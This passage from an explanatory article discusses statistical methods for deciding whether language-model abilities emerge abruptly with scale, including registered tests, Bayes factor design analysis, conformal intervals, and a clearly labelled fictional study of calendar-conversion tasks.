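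The removal result shows that a finished circuit needs all its parts. It doesn't by itself show that the circuit formed suddenly, because a circuit that formed gradually can also fail when it loses one part. Dong is also the sole author and an independent researcher, and the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a registered test that ended undecided. Xun studied six Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training, and asked whether a set of internal milestones shifted with model size or training time. The estimated slope for size was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. Three of the six models showed a trend with training time, which was not a majority. Under the registration, Xun could not lower thresholds, change measures or add seeds after the fact, and so reported "indeterminate" on both questions.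 A registered check of file hashes also caught a corrupted public copy of one model's training history.

No published registered test appears to compare the threshold, breakpoint and chance explanations in frontier models. One obstacle is that developers usually train only one model at each of the largest sizes. They also don't have versions of these models that cannot acquire the ability, and Howe considers such versions essential for measuring false alarms.

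### How often would the method be right?

A rule can be precise and still give the wrong verdict most of the time. The way to find out is to invent data for which the truth is known and see what the rule makes of it:

1. Choose one rival model and draw its parameters from the registered priors.
2. Simulate scores for the planned sizes, seeds, tasks and questions, including variation between runs.
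3. Run the whole analysis, including exclusions and any search for a break, and record the verdict.
4. Repeat this several thousand times for every rival.
5. Make a table of how often each truth leads to each verdict.

*A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019) describes this procedure for experiments analysed with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The researcher sets an upper and a lower boundary, and results between them count as inconclusive. If two hypotheses start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of 6 gives the favoured one a probability of 86%. The simulations show how often a study of the planned size would cross the wrong boundary.

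The finished table has to be read both for how often the method recognises data from each model and for how often it is right when it picks that model. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives an example with five models of how people learn from rewards. The fitting method always recognised data from the simplest model, but it also chose that model for much of the data from the others, so its choice of the simplest model was right only 54% of the time. It recognised data from the most complex model in just 30% of cases, but was right 97% of the time when it picked that model.

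### Why the winning model looks too certain

These simulations assume that one of the rivals is true. When all of them are wrong, the probabilities can mislead badly. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with two models of a coin, one giving heads a probability of 20% and the other 80%. Suppose the coin is fair, so both models are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses with 52 heads and 48 tails, the odds are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, in favour of the second model. In 76% of 100-toss experiments, the odds for one model or the other would be at least that high.

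The same thing happens in published research. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a comparison of nine models of the economy in which one had received a probability of 99%. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, one of the models again received more than 99%, but five different models did so across those resamples.

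They traced overconfidence to three conditions, all of which can arise in a scaling study. First, the rival models make very different predictions, as a straight line and a sudden break do at large sizes. Second, the models are flexible in different ways. Third, the models underestimate the noise, as they will if the researcher leaves out variation between runs.

Resampling whole training runs shows whether a different model could easily have won. The researcher should also simulate data from curves that are not among the candidates, such as a gentle bend, and require the winning model to fit the real data well in absolute terms. A model can have a 99% probability relative to the other candidates even if data simulated from it never look like the real results.

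### Intervals that don't need the right model

Split-conformal prediction gives intervals with a guaranteed average coverage even if the model behind them is wrong. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic version:

1. Fit any model to one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict n other results, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
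3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number k, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, for a 90% interval.
4. Put that error on either side of each new prediction.

If the calibration results and the new one come from the same source in no particular order, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it is among the k smallest at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model predicts poorly, but its intervals will then be wide.

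Howe's study has 15 calibration seeds, so k is 15 and the interval extends as far as the largest error. With fewer than nine calibration results, k exceeds n and no finite 90% interval exists. With five seeds, a finite interval can guarantee coverage of at most 5/6, or about 83%.

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasises. For sets of 15 points, the average coverage is 94%, but about one set in five (0.9¹⁵ = 21%) gives intervals with true coverage below 90%.

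The greater problem for scaling studies is that the guarantee requires old and new results to come from the same source. Errors on models with 1 billion parameters do not come from the same source as an error at 10 billion, especially if the question is whether something changes in between. Howe's fixed delay, for example, failed at a new learning rate. The guarantee can hold for new seeds at a size already in the calibration set, or for new tasks from the same pool, but it can't support extrapolation to larger models.

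### An invented study, from registration to verdict

The following study is fictional, but the probabilities are calculated from its stated assumptions. A team has noticed that public models suddenly become able to convert dates between calendars somewhere between 0.8 and 1.6 billion parameters. The team wants to know whether the jump comes from steady progress crossing a pass mark, from a break in the latent score, or from chance between runs. It registers this plan:

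- **Models.** Six sizes from 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters, each twice the last, with five seeds per size and one training recipe.
- **Tasks.** Three new calendar tasks, A, B and C, with one-token answers. The original task served only for the pilot.
- **Held out.** The two largest sizes on all three tasks. The team fits a straight line to the mean margins of the four smaller sizes on each task and extends it.
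- **Smallest break that matters.** One logit above the line, which is about what three doublings in size normally add.
- **Primary score.** A run "breaks away" if its margin, averaged over the three tasks, is more than 0.5 logits above the line. The score is the number of held-out runs, out of ten, that do so.

In the pilot, runs of the same size varied with a standard deviation of about 0.3 logits. The team therefore expects 5% of runs to cross the 0.5-logit mark by luck under steady progress, and 95% to cross it after a break of one logit. Under the chance explanation, the share of runs that cross is 20%, 50% or 80%, with equal probability. The three explanations start out equally likely, and the team accepts one if its final probability is at least 90%.

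Before training anything, the team works out the probabilities for every possible result.

| Runs that break away | Steady progress | Chance | Break | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 6% | 0% | Steady progress |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0% | Undecided |
| 2 | 39% | 61% | 0% | Undecided |
| 3 to 7 | at most 9% | at least 91% | at most 9% | Chance |
| 8 | 0% | 61% | 39% | Undecided |
| 9 | 0% | 23% | 77% | Undecided |
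| 10 | 0% | 6% | 94% | Break |

It then calculates how often each truth would lead to each verdict.

| Truth | Verdict: steady progress | Verdict: chance | Verdict: break | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 60% | 1% | 0% | 39% |
| Chance | 4% | 51% | 4% | 42% |
| Break | 0% | 1% | 60% | 39% |

The plan rarely leads to a wrong verdict, but it often leaves the question undecided. With ten seeds per size, the team would detect a break 74% of the time instead of 60%, but it doesn't have the budget for that and accepts the risk. The calculation also treats the fitted line as exact. A full simulation would redraw the small models each time, so errors in the line would shift all ten runs in the same direction and make the verdicts less certain.

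Testing truths outside the list reveals a flaw. After a real break of only 0.5 logits, about half the runs would cross the mark, and the rule would report chance 89% of the time. The team therefore registers three further checks, each of which can only change a verdict to undecided:

- **For chance,** at most two of the ten runs may lie within 0.2 logits of the mark, because chance should produce two separate groups. A break of 0.5 logits would pass this check only about 6% of the time.
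- **For a break,** the average gap above the line at 3.2 billion parameters must be less than 1.5 times the gap at 1.6 billion. If the trend were a steady quadratic bend, it would be 2.2 times as large.
- **Also for a break,** each task must end further above its line than any of 19 ordinary tasks on the same models. By the conformal argument, another ordinary task would do so at most 5% of the time. Poorly tuned small models would probably push the ordinary tasks above their lines too.

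The team trains the models and gets these results. Each margin is the average of five seeds, and the line's prediction is in brackets.

| Parameters | Margin, task A | Margin, task B | Margin, task C | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | −3.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 | 2% |
| 0.2 billion | −2.7 | −1.8 | −3.2 | 3% |
| 0.4 billion | −2.5 | −1.7 | −2.7 | 4% |
| 0.8 billion | −2.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | 6% |
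| 1.6 billion | −0.5 (−1.8) | −0.2 (−1.2) | −0.6 (−2.0) | 36% (9%) |
| 3.2 billion | +0.2 (−1.5) | +0.1 (−1.0) | +0.1 (−1.6) | 54% (13%) |

The mean margins reached zero between 1.6 and 3.2 billion parameters on all three tasks. If progress had continued along the lines, they would have reached zero only at 60 to 80 billion. The five runs at 1.6 billion were 0.9 to 1.6 logits above the line, and the five at 3.2 billion were 1.2 to 1.8 logits above it. All ten runs departed from the line, so the probability of a break is 94%.

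The checks agree. The gap grew only 1.2-fold between the two sizes, and the largest gap on an ordinary task was 0.4 logits. The registered verdict is that the latent score breaks between 0.8 and 1.6 billion parameters, for this recipe and these tasks.

If the weakest run at 1.6 billion parameters had ended 0.1 logits above the line instead of 0.9, the average margin at that size would be only 0.16 logits lower, and the accuracy curve would look almost the same. But only nine runs out of ten would have broken away from the line, the probability of a break would drop to 77%, and the verdict would be undecided.

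An "undecided" verdict would still be informative in that case, because the result practically rules out steady progress and leaves two explanations, a break with one unlucky run or a high success rate that depends on the seed. More runs could distinguish between them, if the registration allows it. Five further successes would raise the probability of a break to 89%, and ten would raise it to 95%.

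The verdict also depends on the registered priors. A reader who initially considered chance three times as likely as a break would put the probability of a break at 85% even after ten successes out of ten. The team should publish the Bayes factor of about 17 in favour of a break over chance, so that readers can apply their own priors.

### Before calling it a new mechanism

Even with all ten runs above the line, the team can't say that the larger models have a new mechanism, because a break in the margins doesn't identify one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends examining the models' internal computation as well as their scores, across sizes and seeds, using the same prompts.

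The team would have to find a component that does the calendar conversion in the 1.6- and 3.2-billion-parameter models, show that the smaller models lack it, and run the removal test with its control. It should register these tests in advance too, including how much of the gain must disappear when the component is removed, because a network has so many components that one of them will fit almost any explanation.

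In Pythia models of every size, Xun's probe could read the target information from the internal activity almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing the activity along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push. A probe that succeeds only in the larger calendar models would therefore be a reason to run the removal test, but it couldn't replace that test.

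Internal evidence could also help with an undecided result. If the nine successful runs all relied on the same component and the failed run lacked it, the team could conclude that the ability depends on that component. The team would still need to run more seeds to find out whether such failures are rare or normally happen in one run in five.
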